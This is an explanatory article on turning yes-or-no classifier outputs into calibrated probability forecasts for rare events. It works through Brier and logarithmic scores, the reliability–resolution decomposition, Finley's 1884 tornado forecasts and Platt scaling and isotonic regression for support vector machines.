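# Turning a deterministic classifier into a probability forecast for rare events, and checking its calibration

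## Decisions, scores and probabilities, and how a probability forecast is tested

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, such as days with and without a tornado, or fraudulent and honest card payments. Many classifiers output only a yes or a no. A probability forecast gives each case a number between 0 and 1 and leaves the decision to whoever has to act on it. Turning a classifier's output into a probability, and then checking how good that probability is, is an old problem. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, trace it to weather forecasting, decades before machine learning became an academic field. Rare events make it harder because there are few of them to learn from or check against, and because some common measures of success become misleading when nearly every case is a non-event.

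Most classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold to reach a yes-or-no decision. A support vector machine, for instance, draws a boundary between the two classes and computes how far each case lies from it. That distance ranks the cases, but a distance of 1.7 is not a probability. Some scores range from 0 to 1 but are still unreliable as probabilities. Silva Filho and colleagues cite naive Bayes, which treats each input as independent evidence, as a common example. The decision holds less information than the score, because a case just over the threshold and a case far beyond it get the same decision.

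Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2023) stress in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, a guide for Swiss actuaries, that the inputs hardly ever determine the outcome. This also limits how good any verdict can be. Two mornings with identical instrument readings can end differently, so a forecaster can honestly give only a probability for either.

### Why users with different costs need the probability

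Suppose that protection against an event costs C whether or not the event comes, and that an event without protection causes a loss L which protection would have avoided. If the event has probability p, doing nothing costs pL on average and acting costs C. Acting is cheaper when pL is greater than C, that is, when

p > C / L.

*GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, credits this cost–loss model to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977). *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) gives the example of a 10% forecast probability of rain, at which only users with a cost–loss ratio below 10% act.

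Machine-learning texts usually express the rule in terms of errors. In *The Why and How of Classifier Calibration*, Flach derives the threshold as the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of one false alarm and one miss, so if false alarms are four times as costly as misses, the threshold is 0.8. This is the same rule, because a false alarm wastes C and a miss costs L − C more than acting would have, which gives a threshold of C / (C + (L − C)) = C / L. For rare and damaging events the threshold tends to be close to 0 because, as *GenCast* notes, preparing is often worthwhile even when the event has a small probability.

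A yes-or-no classifier has one threshold built in, so it is useful only to users within some range of cost–loss ratios. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (Almeida, Otero and colleagues, 2026) measured that range for Aardvark, an AI weather model that issues a single forecast, and for a version modified to issue 49 slightly different forecasts, so that the share showing an event could serve as its probability. The events were values in the top or bottom tenth of the local climate for variables such as temperature, wind and pressure. One day ahead, the single forecast was useful only to users with cost–loss ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble was useful from 0.01 to 0.89. Some of that gain came from better forecasting, since the modification also cut the average error in one-day forecasts by 8%. But users with ratios such as 0.02 or 0.8 also needed their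 own thresholds, which a single yes-or-no forecast cannot provide.

This assumes that the stated probability matches how often the event occurs. If the event occurs only 3% of the time when the forecast is 10%, every user with a cost-loss ratio between 3% and 10% will act on that forecast and lose money on average.

### The two-by-two table, and why accuracy misleads

Take 1,000 days, on 20 of which the event happens. The base rate is 2%. A forecaster states 10% on 100 of the days, and the event happens on 12 of them. On the other 900 days the forecaster states 1%, and the event happens on 8. A user whose threshold is 5% turns these forecasts into yes on 100 days and no on 900:

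| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 12 hits | 88 false alarms | 100 |
| No | 8 misses | 892 correct negatives | 900 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts, here (12 + 892) / 1,000, or 90.4%. A forecaster who never says yes gets 98%, because the event occurs in only 2% of cases, so accuracy wrongly ranks that forecaster above the classifier. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body linked to the World Meteorological Organization, illustrates its measures with a more common event, using an invented year of forecasts in which rain falls on 105 days out of 365. Those forecasts are right 83% of the time, and always forecasting no rain would be right 71% of the time, so accuracy ranks the two sensibly.

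Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which is correct only for a user whose cost–loss ratio is one half. Few people who protect themselves against rare disasters have that ratio. Even so, when Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, with a share above 50%. Researchers at the third, a health conference, preferred the area under the ROC curve.

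Calculating two rates from the table, one for events and one for non-events, avoids the problem. The detection rate is the share of events for which the forecaster said yes, 12 / 20 = 0.60. The false detection rate is the share of non-events for which the forecaster said yes, 88 / 980 = 0.09. (The similarly named false alarm ratio divides by the number of yes forecasts instead, giving 88 / 100 = 0.88.) The detection rate minus the false detection rate is the Peirce skill score (PSS), which many solar physicists call the true skill statistic. Here it is 0.51. A forecaster who always says yes or always says no scores 0.

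PSS also fixes the relative value of hits and false alarms. One more hit raises it by 1/20 and one more false alarm lowers it by 1/980, so a hit counts for as much as 49 false alarms. That weighting is right only for a user whose cost–loss ratio equals the base rate of 2%. The working group likewise warns that the score gives too much weight to the detection rate when events are rare.

The same table shows which users benefit from the forecast. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a paper on forecasting extreme rain up to six hours ahead, computes a user's total expense as C for every yes plus L for every miss. Following the verdicts above costs 100C + 8L, never acting costs 20L, and always acting costs 1,000C. The forecast therefore beats never acting when C / L is below 12%, and beats always acting when C / L is above 0.89%. These limits are the frequencies of events on the yes days and on the no days.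 A user whose C / L is outside them does better to ignore the forecast and either always act or never act.

Lowering the threshold catches more events but raises more false alarms. The ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve plots the detection rate against the false detection rate as the threshold changes. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen event has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting half. For the 1,000 days, it is 0.76. The ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be the same if the forecaster had stated 90% and 50% instead of 10% and 1%, but a user with a 5% threshold would then have acted on all 1,000 days.

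### What calibration means

Calibration is the property that the ROC curve misses. Write X for the inputs, f(X) for the forecast, and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 when the event happens and Y = 0 when it does not. The forecast is calibrated if, for every probability p that it takes,

P( Y = 1 | f(X) = p ) = p.

In words, the event happens in a share p of the cases with a forecast of p. No single case can confirm or refute this. Silva Filho and colleagues quote an old explanation from the UK Met Office, which told the public that a dry day does not make an 80% forecast of rain wrong, and that the forecast must be tested over many days on which it was given. Rare events require even more cases, because a hundred cases with a forecast of 1% include only about one event.

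### The Brier score, the logarithmic score and skill

Comparing frequencies takes many cases at each forecast value. A scoring rule works case by case: it assigns each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known, and the average penalty measures the forecaster. The best known comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried about forecasters who study the scoring system harder than the weather, and he wanted a score that would give them no reason to. In its modern form, for N forecasts pᵢ with outcomes yᵢ, the Brier score is

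B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

A perfect forecast has a Brier score of zero. Brier added the squared errors for the event and for its absence, so his scores are twice the modern ones. His example of ten rain forecasts scored 0.19, which is 0.095 under the modern definition.

The score does what Brier wanted because it is proper: a forecaster expects the lowest penalty by stating the probability they believe. Let that belief be q and let the forecaster state p. The expected penalty is

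q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Nothing the forecaster states can change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest, at zero, only when p = q.

Some reasonable-looking penalties fail this test. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, consider the absolute, rather than squared, difference between forecast and outcome. Its expected value is q + p(1 − 2q), which for any q below one half is lowest at p = 0. Under that rule, a forecaster of rare events would score best by stating 0% every day, even on days when they believed the probability was 10%.

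The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. It differs from the Brier score in how it treats very low probabilities, which are common in forecasts of rare events. If the event happens, lowering the forecast from 1% to 0.1% raises the Brier penalty only from 0.980 to 0.998, but raises the logarithmic penalty from 4.6 to 6.9. If the event happens after a forecast of exactly 0%, the logarithmic penalty is infinite, and so is the average over all forecasts. Whether this is desirable depends on how seriously a user would take a forecast of 0%.

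Neither number means much alone, because rare events produce low scores for everyone. Stating the base rate b on every occasion gives a Brier score of b(1 − b), which at 2% is 0.0196, a figure that would look superb for a coin toss. The Brier skill score, or BSS, takes this out by measuring the improvement:

BSS = 1 − B / (b(1 − b)).

The skill score is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for a forecast no better than the base rate, and negative for a worse one. Jolliffe and Stephenson caution that if the base rate comes from the test cases themselves, as it usually does, the skill score is strictly proper only in the limit of a large sample. The choice of reference matters more in practice. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, points out that the base rate is easy to beat wherever seasons, trends or persistence make some periods riskier than others, and that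 beating such a weak reference exaggerates a forecast's worth.

On the 1,000 days, the 10% forecasts contribute 12 × 0.9² + 88 × 0.1² = 10.60 to the sum of squared errors, and the 1% forecasts contribute 8 × 0.99² + 892 × 0.01² = 7.93. The Brier score is 18.53 / 1,000 = 0.01853, and the BSS is 1 − 0.01853 / 0.0196, about 0.055. Although this BSS is small, the event was 13.5 times as frequent on the 10% days as on the 1% days, and that difference would matter to any user with a cost–loss ratio of a few per cent.

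### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts, and the split explains where that 0.055 comes from. Group the cases by forecast. Group k contains nₖ cases with the same forecast pₖ, and the event happens in a share oₖ of them. Within the group, the average squared error is

(pₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ),

which is the identity from the proof above, with the observed frequency in place of the forecaster's belief. Now average over the groups, giving each a weight nₖ/N. The quantity oₖ(1 − oₖ) is the variance of the outcomes inside a group. By the law of total variance, the average variance inside the groups equals the variance of all the outcomes together, b(1 − b), minus the variance between the groups. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) takes this same route.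 The result is

B = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − b)² + b(1 − b),

or reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. The naming is awkward: the reliability term measures failures of calibration, so a reliable forecast has a reliability term of zero. Resolution measures how far the observed frequencies in the groups differ from the base rate, and more of it is better. Uncertainty depends only on the event.

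For the 1,000 days:

| Forecast | Days | Observed frequency | Share of reliability term | Share of resolution term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 12% | 0.000040 | 0.001000 |
| 1% | 900 | 0.89% | 0.000001 | 0.000111 |
| All | 1,000 | 2% | 0.000041 | 0.001111 |

Then the Brier score is 0.000041 − 0.001111 + 0.0196 = 0.01853, as before. Dividing by the uncertainty shows that BSS = (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty. A forecast therefore beats the base rate only if its resolution exceeds its reliability term. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) treats this as the mark of a useful forecast.

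In Siegert's interpretation, the reliability term is the amount by which the Brier score would fall if every forecast were replaced by the observed frequency of its group, so that 10% becomes 12% and 1% becomes 0.89%. Resolution is how much lower the Brier score of these corrected forecasts is than that of always forecasting the base rate. In the example, perfect correction would raise the BSS only from 0.055 to 0.057, so the score is low because of low resolution rather than poor calibration. Resolution is low because the event usually does not occur even on days with a 10% forecast.

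Zhu and Ebert state that a statistical correction can, in principle, always restore reliability, but it cannot add resolution. If a classifier gives the same output for dangerous days and safe ones, relabelling that output cannot separate them. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every strictly proper score, including the logarithmic score, splits in the same way as the Brier score.

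There is still something odd about a BSS of 0.055 for a forecast with a clear use. Flores and colleagues supply the missing piece by reading the Brier score as an average over users. Imagine users with every cost–loss ratio c between 0 and 1, in equal numbers, each with a loss of 1. On a day without the event, the users with c below p act for nothing and waste c each, which averages to p²/2. On a day with the event, the users with c above p fail to act and lose 1 − c more than protection would have cost them, which averages to (1 − p)²/2. The Brier score is twice this average excess expense. (Their theorem leaves out the factor of 2, which affects no ranking.)

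About 83% of the Brier score for stating 2% every day comes from users with cost ratios above 10%. Neither that constant forecast nor the 10%-and-1% forecast would lead these users to act, so they gain nothing from switching between the two, but they dominate the average. Among users with ratios between 1% and 10%, the 10%-and-1% forecast cuts the average excess expense by 32%. Flores and colleagues report that Assel and others raised this objection to the Brier score in medicine in 2017. Flores and colleagues address it with a version of the score that averages only over a plausible range of cost ratios. The logarithmic score partly addresses it too, because it gives more weight to very low and very high ratios. By that score, the forecasts on the 1,000 days improve on the base rate by 16%.

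### Drawing and reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram compares forecast probabilities with observed frequencies. The forecaster sorts the forecasts into bins and plots the share of cases in each bin where the event occurred (vertical) against the bin's average forecast (horizontal). If the forecasts are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance scatter in a finite sample. A point above the diagonal means that events were more frequent than forecast, and a point below it means that they were less frequent. The reliability term of the decomposition is calculated from the points' vertical distances from the diagonal, and the resolution term from their vertical distances from a horizontal line at the base rate.

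Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce an early example, a table of 123 rain forecasts that Cleve Hallenbeck published in 1920. In the 40% to 49% bin, rain followed 8 of 15 forecasts, or 53%, so that point lies above the diagonal. In the 20% to 29% bin, rain followed 7 of 31, or 23%, slightly below the middle of the bin. The two highest bins held one forecast each, and rain followed both. Their observed frequency was therefore 100%, but a single forecast is very little evidence. For this reason, a diagram should also show the number of forecasts in each bin, usually as a small histogram.

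The pattern of the points suggests how to correct the forecasts. If the observed frequencies are less extreme than the forecasts at both ends, the forecaster is overconfident and should move the probabilities towards the middle. If the frequencies are more extreme, the forecaster is underconfident and should move the probabilities towards 0 and 1. If all the points lie below the diagonal, the probabilities are too high throughout.

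Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between forecast and observed frequency over the bins, with each bin weighted by its number of forecasts:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) |oₖ − pₖ|,

where pₖ is now the average forecast in bin k. For the 1,000 days it is 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.0011 = 0.003.

The choice of bins strongly affects the diagram and the ECE, especially for rare events. Ten bins of equal width are common, but they put all 1,000 forecasts in the lowest bin, which runs from 0 to 10% inclusive. The diagram then has a single point, with an average forecast of 1.9% and an observed frequency of 2%, and the ECE drops to 0.001 although no forecast has changed. Bins with equal numbers of forecasts work better, and there are now methods that don't use bins.

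A more serious limitation of ECE, shared by every measure of calibration alone, is that it does not show whether a forecaster can tell one case from another. Suppose a forecaster states 2% on each of the 1,000 days. Events follow 2% of these forecasts, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. The diagram has one point, exactly on the diagonal, and the ECE is zero. The resolution is also zero, because the only group has an observed frequency equal to the base rate. The BSS is 0 and the area under the ROC curve is 0.5, the value for guessing. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) makes the same point about football, where a constant forecast at the base rate is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish between cases. This forecaster still has a lower ECE than the one who picked out 100 days containing 12 of the 20 events (0 against 0.003). Silva Filho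 and colleagues therefore advise using ECE together with a proper score.

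## Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884: probabilities from a record of yes and no

In the spring of 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, tried to forecast tornadoes. At 7 a.m. and 3 p.m. he used the latest surface weather map to classify conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States as favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually over the next eight hours. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, reconstructs the experiment and the quarrel that followed. Finley counted a favourable forecast as correct only if at least one funnel cloud passed clearly inside the district during the forecast period. He published his forecasting rules in 1888. The first one listed on NOAA's history page *Finley's Rules* is a well-defined area of low pressure, moving slowly enough to draw heat and moisture northward into its southeast quadrant.

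Adding up Finley's counts for March, April and May gives this table:

| Forecast | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

The base rate is 51 / 2,803, or 1.8%.

### The dispute over 96.6%

Finley was right on 2,708 of the 2,803 occasions, or 96.6%. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, attributes that figure to Finley himself, but by Murphy's account Finley printed percentages by district and month, and the pooled table came later. Critics replied within weeks. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, quotes a letter to *Science* in which "G" complained that "an ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still be right 95% of the time. In September the geologist G. K. Gilbert, who may have been "G", calculated that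 forecasting no tornado every time would have been right on 2,752 of the occasions, or 98.2%. Gilbert argued that Finley was wrong to treat a correct yes and a correct no as equally difficult.

Gilbert's own measure ignored the correct noes and divided the hits by the number of occasions with a tornado, a yes forecast or both, which gives 28 / 123, or 0.23. The philosopher C. S. Peirce instead imagined that an infallible witness answers some share of the questions and an ignorant one answers the rest at random, and he calculated what share would reproduce the table. For Finley, the infallible witness's share is 0.523, and the ignorant witness says yes about 5% of the time. This share, known as the Peirce skill score, equals the detection rate, 28 / 51 = 0.549, minus the false detection rate, 72 / 2,752 = 0.026.

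### Replacing each verdict with what followed it

A tornado followed 28 of Finley's 100 "yes" forecasts and 23 of his 2,703 "no" forecasts. The simplest conversion therefore replaces every "yes" with a 28% probability of a tornado and every "no" with 0.85%. The meteorologist Wladimir Köppen published essentially these percentages in 1893, though he used them to judge the forecasts and did not propose issuing them as forecasts. According to Murphy, the first forecasts to express uncertainty numerically date from 1906.

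Bayes' rule leads to the same two numbers from the error rates. Write H for the detection rate, F for the false detection rate and b for the base rate. Then

P(tornado | yes) = Hb / (Hb + F(1 − b)).

The numerator is the share of all occasions that had both a yes and a tornado, 0.549 × 0.0182 = 0.0100. The denominator adds the share that had a yes and no tornado, 0.0262 × 0.9818 = 0.0257. The result is 0.0100 / 0.0357 = 0.28. For a no,

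P(tornado | no) = (1 − H)b / ((1 − H)b + (1 − F)(1 − b)) = 0.0082 / 0.9643 = 0.0085.

For Finley's own record, this calculation gives the same result as a simple division but takes more steps. But it keeps the base rate as a separate number, so a forecaster can replace it when moving to another place or season.

### The same decisions with a better score

Someone who takes Finley literally reads yes as 100% and no as 0%. Each of his 95 errors then adds a full 1 to the sum of squared errors, and the Brier score is 95 / 2,803 = 0.03389. Stating the base rate every time scores 0.0182 × 0.9818 = 0.01786. The Brier skill score is

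BSS = 1 − 0.03389 / 0.01786 = −0.90.

By this measure Finley did much worse than someone who never looked at a map. After the conversion, the yeses contribute 28 × 0.72² + 72 × 0.28² = 20.16 to the sum and the noes contribute 23 × 0.9915² + 2,680 × 0.0085² = 22.80. The Brier score falls to 42.96 / 2,803 = 0.01533, and

BSS = 1 − 0.01533 / 0.01786 = +0.14.

Converting Finley's forecasts to probabilities does not change his judgement, and any user with a threshold between 0.85% and 28% acts on the same 100 occasions with or without the conversion. It does matter to users outside that range. A user with a cost–loss ratio of 40% who took each yes as a certainty would spend the equivalent of 40 losses on protection and avoid only 28, but would not buy protection if told the probability was 28%.

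In 1885, before the Brier score existed, the mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed a measure that comes to 0.142 for Finley's table. It is the squared correlation between forecasts and outcomes, and it agrees exactly with the figure of 0.14 for two reasons. The reliability term is zero when the probabilities are the observed frequencies of the same record, and resolution divided by uncertainty equals the squared correlation when the forecast takes only two values.

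Stephenson gives an example in which accuracy and Doolittle's measure move in opposite directions. If Finley had tossed a coin before each yes and issued the forecast only on heads, he would have lost about half his hits, but his accuracy would have risen to 97.4%. Doolittle's measure and the BSS of the converted forecasts would both have dropped from 0.142 to 0.068.

Stephenson also judges that the forecasts were clearly better than chance but of little use to almost anyone. That judgement seems too harsh for someone responsible for a whole district, such as an organiser of relief crews, whose cost–loss ratio could easily lie between 0.85% and 28%. It is fairer for a single farm, whose own risk after a yes was far below 28% because most tornadoes in the district would miss it.

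### How far to trust 28% and 0.85%

The conversion produces only two probabilities. Finley presumably found some maps more alarming than others, but his record doesn't show which. The 23 tornadoes he missed are in the same group as 2,680 occasions without a tornado, so they all get the same forecast probability, 0.85%.

Both numbers also rest on few tornadoes. Stephenson recommends the score interval for proportions like these. For an observed frequency p̂ in n cases it runs between

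( p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 28 out of 100 this gives 20% to 37%, and for 23 out of 2,703 it gives 0.57% to 1.27%. So the probability after a no is uncertain by a factor of more than two, even with 2,703 cases behind it.

The true uncertainty is larger, because the formula assumes independent cases and neighbouring districts share their weather. In May, the same tornado could also count twice, because Finley's afternoon forecast covered the last eight hours of his 16-hour morning forecast. Finley warned that his 800 or so reporting stations could not cover the territory. If a tornado followed a yes but nobody reported it, the forecast went into the table as a false alarm, which would make 28% too low.

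Another problem with the BSS of 0.14 is that it scores the two probabilities on the same occasions used to fit them. The counts allow a stricter test because they come in four batches (March, April, and the two kinds of May forecast). If the probabilities and the reference base rate for each batch are estimated only from the other three, the BSS falls to 0.08. Most of the drop comes from March, when a tornado followed only 6 of 43 yes forecasts (14%), compared with the 39% estimated from the other batches.

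Finley's later forecasts allow a small test of the 28% figure from 1884. In *Verification of Tornado Predictions* (1887), Hazen counted 8 hits, 32 false alarms and 13 misses in Finley's forecasts for June 1885. A tornado followed 20% of the yeses. With only 40 yeses, the 95% interval is 10% to 35%, which includes 28%. The squared errors over those 40 forecasts add up to 32 if a yes is treated as a probability of 100%, 7.7 if the 1884 base rate is used instead, and 6.7 if 28% is used. Using 28% therefore still helped a year later, although it was probably somewhat too high.

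### Moving the forecasts to a region with a tenth of the tornadoes

Suppose that someone applies Finley's method where the base rate is 0.18% instead of 1.8%, and that H and F stay the same. Bayes' rule now gives

P(tornado | yes) = 0.00100 / (0.00100 + 0.02612) = 3.7%,

and the probability after a no falls to 0.08%. False alarms depend on the number of quiet occasions, which has barely changed, while there are only a tenth as many tornadoes to hit.

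The calculation is easier in odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence. A yes multiplies the odds of a tornado by H / F, about 21, and a no multiplies them by (1 − H) / (1 − F), about 0.46. These two factors stay the same in the new region, and only the starting odds change. That change moves the interval for the probability of a tornado after a yes from 20–37% to roughly 2.4–5.6%.

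A forecaster who kept the old probabilities of 28% after a yes and 0.85% after a no would have a BSS of −0.90 in the new region, by coincidence the same as for the literal reading of Finley's own record. The corrected probabilities give a BSS of +0.02. This time the correction also changes decisions, since a user with a cost–loss ratio of 10% should act on a yes in the original districts but ignore it in the new region.

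### When the error rates do not stay fixed

The correction assumes that tornado days look the same to the forecaster in both regions, that quiet days do too, and that only the proportion of tornado days differs. Whether that is true depends on why tornadoes are rarer in the new region.

In a region where tornadoes are a tenth as common, the meaning of a yes depends on why they are rarer. If threatening weather maps are nearly as common there but seldom lead to a tornado, the false alarm rate F stays about the same and a yes means a 3.7% chance of a tornado. If threatening maps are a tenth as common and each is as dangerous as before, Finley would say yes a tenth as often, F would drop from 2.6% to 0.26%, and a yes would still mean a 28% chance. Correcting for the base rate in this second case would make the forecast probability too low by a factor of more than seven.

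The second case can arise without a change of region. If we added 2,803 winter occasions, all correct noes, to Finley's record, the base rate and the false detection rate would both halve, but the frequency after a yes would remain 28%. Hazen came close to this point when he argued that critics should have used the risk on perhaps 50 especially dangerous days a year, rather than the risk on any of the 365.

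Hazen also wrote that conditions which almost always produced a tornado in the Mississippi valley had no such effect in Texas or east of the Allegheny Mountains. A forecaster who relied on the same signs in those regions would raise more false alarms or miss more tornadoes, and the factor of 21 would shrink. George Curtis, of the Signal Service, objected in 1887 that Gilbert's allowance for lucky hits ignored differences in tornado frequency between districts. As Beh explains, Curtis wanted a separate calculation for each district.

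Finley's own figures show how unstable the error rates can be, even with one forecaster in one spring. The last column applies Bayes' rule with each batch's own base rate and the error rates of the whole record:

| Batch | Base rate | Detection rate | False detection rate | Tornado frequency after a yes | Bayes' rule with pooled error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1.7% | 46% | 4.9% | 14% (6 of 43) | 26% |
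| April | 1.5% | 79% | 1.5% | 44% (11 of 25) | 24% |
| May, 8 hours | 2.5% | 57% | 0.4% | 80% (8 of 10) | 35% |
| May, 16 hours | 1.9% | 30% | 3.6% | 14% (3 of 22) | 28% |

The base rate hardly moved, but the false detection rate varied by a factor of 13. Chance explains some of the spread in the fifth column, but probably not all of it. If every yes had carried a 28% chance of a tornado, ten of them would include eight or more tornadoes only about once in a thousand tries. Bayes' rule predicts frequencies between 24% and 35%, while the observed ones range from 14% to 80%. Finley may have become more cautious after March, or the spring weather may have become easier to read. We cannot tell which from the counts, and adjusting the base rate would not correct for either change.

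In a new region, the safest course is to count again how often a tornado follows a yes. About one tornado would be expected in 30 yeses if the true probability were 3.7%, and about eight if it were 28%, so even a short local record would usually be enough to tell whether the correction was right.

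## Support vector machines: mapping a score to a probability

Finley left only verdicts, so all 100 of his yeses had to share one probability. A score can support a different probability for every case. The support vector machine, or SVM, computes its score from the inputs x as

f(x) = w · x + b,

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and it says yes when f(x) is positive. The cases with f(x) = 0 form the boundary. Dividing f(x) by the length of w gives the distance from that boundary, positive on the event side and negative on the other. (Many SVMs transform the inputs first, so a boundary that is flat among the transformed inputs is curved among the original ones.)

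Training makes the strip between f = −1 and f = 1 as wide as possible, subject to a penalty for every case inside the strip or on the wrong side of it. Events at f = 1.2 and f = 6 both have zero penalty, so training does not tie the size of f to how often events occur. Measuring an input in different units also changes the distances, although the chance of the event stays the same. Even f = 0 need not mean a 50% chance, because when the event is rare, the cases on the boundary may well be mostly non-events.

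### Platt's sigmoid

Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, left the SVM as it was and fitted a curve with two parameters to its scores:

P(event | f) = 1 / (1 + exp(Af + B)).

A is negative when higher scores mean more events. With A = −2 and B = 3, a score of 1.7 becomes 60%, a score of 0 becomes 4.7% and a score of −1 becomes 0.7%. The formula is easier to understand in odds, because it amounts to

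ln( p / (1 − p) ) = −Af − B,

a straight line. Each extra unit of score multiplies the odds of the event by the same factor, here e² or about 7.4, much as a yes from Finley multiplied them by 21.

The straight line is an assumption, and Bayes' rule shows when it holds. The log odds after seeing a score equal the log odds of the base rate plus the log of a ratio, the score's frequency among events divided by its frequency among non-events. Platt found in his data that both frequencies changed roughly exponentially with the score. The ratio of two exponentials is also exponential, so its log is a straight line. Flach's encyclopedia entry *Classifier Calibration* (2017) assumes bell curves instead. If the two bell curves have equal spread, the squared terms cancel and the line is still straight. If the spreads differ, a squared term remains and the log odds eventually turn back, so that beyond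 some point a higher score means a lower probability. Platt objected to the bell-curve approach for this reason.

To choose A and B, Platt minimised

F = −Σ ( tᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − tᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ) ),

where pᵢ is the fitted probability for case i and tᵢ is its target, close to 1 for an event and close to 0 for a non-event. This is maximum likelihood, and apart from the targets it is the same as minimising the total logarithmic score. Lin, Lin and Weng (2007), in *A Note on Platt’s Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, proved that F is convex, so it has no false minima in which a search could get stuck. They also found that Platt's published code computed F wrongly and could overflow. On one of their two datasets it produced an average of 589 overflow errors per fit. Their corrected version went into LIBSVM, a widely used SVM library.

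The scores for this fit should come from cases that the SVM did not train on. Training leaves many of the training cases exactly on the edge of the strip, at f = 1 or f = −1, but new cases do not cluster there. Platt suggested keeping 30% of the data out of training, or splitting the data into three parts and scoring each part with an SVM trained on the other two. The three-way split suits rare events better because it uses every event to fit the curve.

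### The smoothed targets

Platt did not use 1 and 0 as targets. With N₊ events and N₋ non-events in the calibration data, he used

t = (N₊ + 1) / (N₊ + 2) for an event and t = 1 / (N₋ + 2) for a non-event.

For 10 events and 990 non-events, the formulas give 11/12 = 0.917 and 1/992 = 0.00101. *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) traces them to Bayes' rule with a uniform prior over the labels. Under that prior, someone who has seen ten cases, all of them events, should give the next such case a probability of 11/12 rather than 1.

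The smoothing matters most when the scores separate the two classes completely, which is quite possible with only ten events. With targets of 1 and 0, a steeper curve would then always fit better, so A would tend to minus infinity and the fitted probabilities to 0 and 1, which is a yes-or-no classification again. With the smoothed targets, F has a minimum at finite values of A and B. If all ten events had one score and all 990 non-events another, the fitted probabilities would be 11/12 for the events and 1/992 for the non-events.

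Smoothing hardly changes the average fitted probability. At the minimum, that average equals the average target, which is (10 × 11/12 + 990 × 1/992) / 1,000, or 1.016%, compared with an observed frequency of 1%.

### Isotonic regression, step by step

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability, so the fit need not follow a straight line. Of the maps that satisfy this, it picks the one with the lowest Brier score on the calibration data. To find that map, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm sorts the cases by score, gives each its own outcome as a starting value, and averages neighbouring values wherever they decrease. The same algorithm can also be used to draw reliability diagrams.

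Here are eight cases, three of them events:

| Score | Outcome | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| −0.9 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/5 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/5 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/5 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The outcomes first drop between the event at −1.2 and the non-event at −0.9, so step 1 averages the two. Step 2 does the same for the cases at −0.5 and 0.2. The non-event at 0.8 is still lower than that pair's average, so step 3 adds it to the block, which lowers the block's value to 1/3. This is less than the 1/2 of the block to its left, so step 4 merges the two into a block of five cases with two events. The values no longer decrease anywhere, so the algorithm stops.

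The result is a step function that assigns 0% to the two lowest scores, 40% to the next five and 100% to the highest. The 0% is based on two cases and the 100% on one.

### Ranking, and what ties do to it

Platt's curve is strictly increasing when A is negative, so a case with a higher score always gets a higher probability. The ROC curve and the area under it therefore stay the same, and any yes-or-no rule based on the score has an equivalent rule based on the probability.

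Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two cases, but it does create ties. The example has 15 pairs of one event and one non-event. The raw score is higher for the event in 10 of them, which gives an area under the ROC curve of 0.67. After pooling, the event is higher in 9 pairs and tied in 6. Ties count half, so the area rises to 12/15, or 0.80. The ranking has not really improved, because the algorithm pooled the stretches where the scores had ranked these eight cases badly. The scores within a block may well help to rank new cases, and the ties discard that information. For example, the cases scored 0.8 and −1.2 now have the same probability, so a user cannot act on the first without also acting on the second.

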